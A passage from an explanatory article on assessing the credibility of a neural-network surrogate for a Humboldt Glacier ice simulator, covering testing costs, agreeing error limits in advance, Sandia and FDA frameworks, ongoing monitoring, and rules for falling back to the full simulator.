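Testing a learned model uses up part of the time it saves. A full simulation of Humboldt takes 123 seconds on average, and one with the network takes 24. Producing the 300 runs for training and testing took about 10 hours of computing, so the network has to replace about 370 full simulations to save that much time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its runs are badly wrong would take another 300 simulations without a failure, or 10 more hours. A simulator with more complete equations of ice flow can be ten times slower, which would raise the 10 hours to about four days. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that costs rise significantly with each level of maturity. Acquesta, a mathematician at Sandia, asks when the benefits of such a model outweigh the difficulty of assessing its credibility.

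Counting failures also requires deciding how large an error is acceptable. He and colleagues say that the differences between the network and the simulator are "likely small in practical applications", but they set no limit in advance. Under Sandia's model, the project or a regulator sets the required levels, and a high score does not establish that the predictions are accurate enough. Under the FDA's draft, the company proposes a plan and can discuss it with the agency early. Glaciers have no comparable authority, so the modellers and the people who will use the prediction have to agree on a limit. They should do so before seeing the test results, because a developer who already knows the error is 10% will be tempted to call 10% acceptable.

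No published case appears to follow all sixteen recommendations. The Humboldt network predates them, and He and colleagues did not test it with several seeds or against measurements of the glacier. Sandia has tried its own questions on prototype examples. A committee of ASME, the American engineering society that publishes standards for validating simulations, is also working on a framework for learned models. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* describes how hard it is to make one framework fit so many different uses.

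### Monitoring and abstention

The FDA draft has a section on maintaining a model's credibility over its life, because the conditions of use can change. *Regulating the invisible hand*, from pharmaphorum, explains that a company's plan should show that its model "is and continues to be accurate".

For Humboldt, scientists could compare each year's new measurements with the prediction, which tests the network and the simulator together. They could also rerun a random sample of the network's cases with the full simulator, which tests the network alone. Suppose 1% of the network's cases fail by exceeding the agreed error limit, and a switch to a warmer climate scenario raises this to 5%. A team that rechecks 20 cases a month should expect about 0.6 failures in three months before the switch and 3 after it. If the team investigates whenever it finds at least three failures in three months, it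 will raise a false alarm in about 2% of three-month periods before the switch, and it will have a 42% chance of missing the change in the first three months after it.

Neither Sandia's six questions nor the FDA's seven steps include a rule for when a model should not make a prediction. Such a rule would be easy to add to the Humboldt network, because the full simulator can do the run instead. The program could switch to the simulator if the thickness or friction leaves the range of the training data, if the run extends past 100 years, or if networks trained with different seeds give conflicting predictions.

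These safeguards would remove much of the speedup. Running five networks instead of one would add about 20 seconds to each run, and handing a tenth of the runs to the full simulator would add another 12 on average. The average run would then take 56 seconds, about twice as fast as the full simulator, compared with five times as fast for one network without safeguards. The safeguards would also miss a bias that all five networks share, such as an underestimate of the ice loss, but the random reruns could still reveal it.
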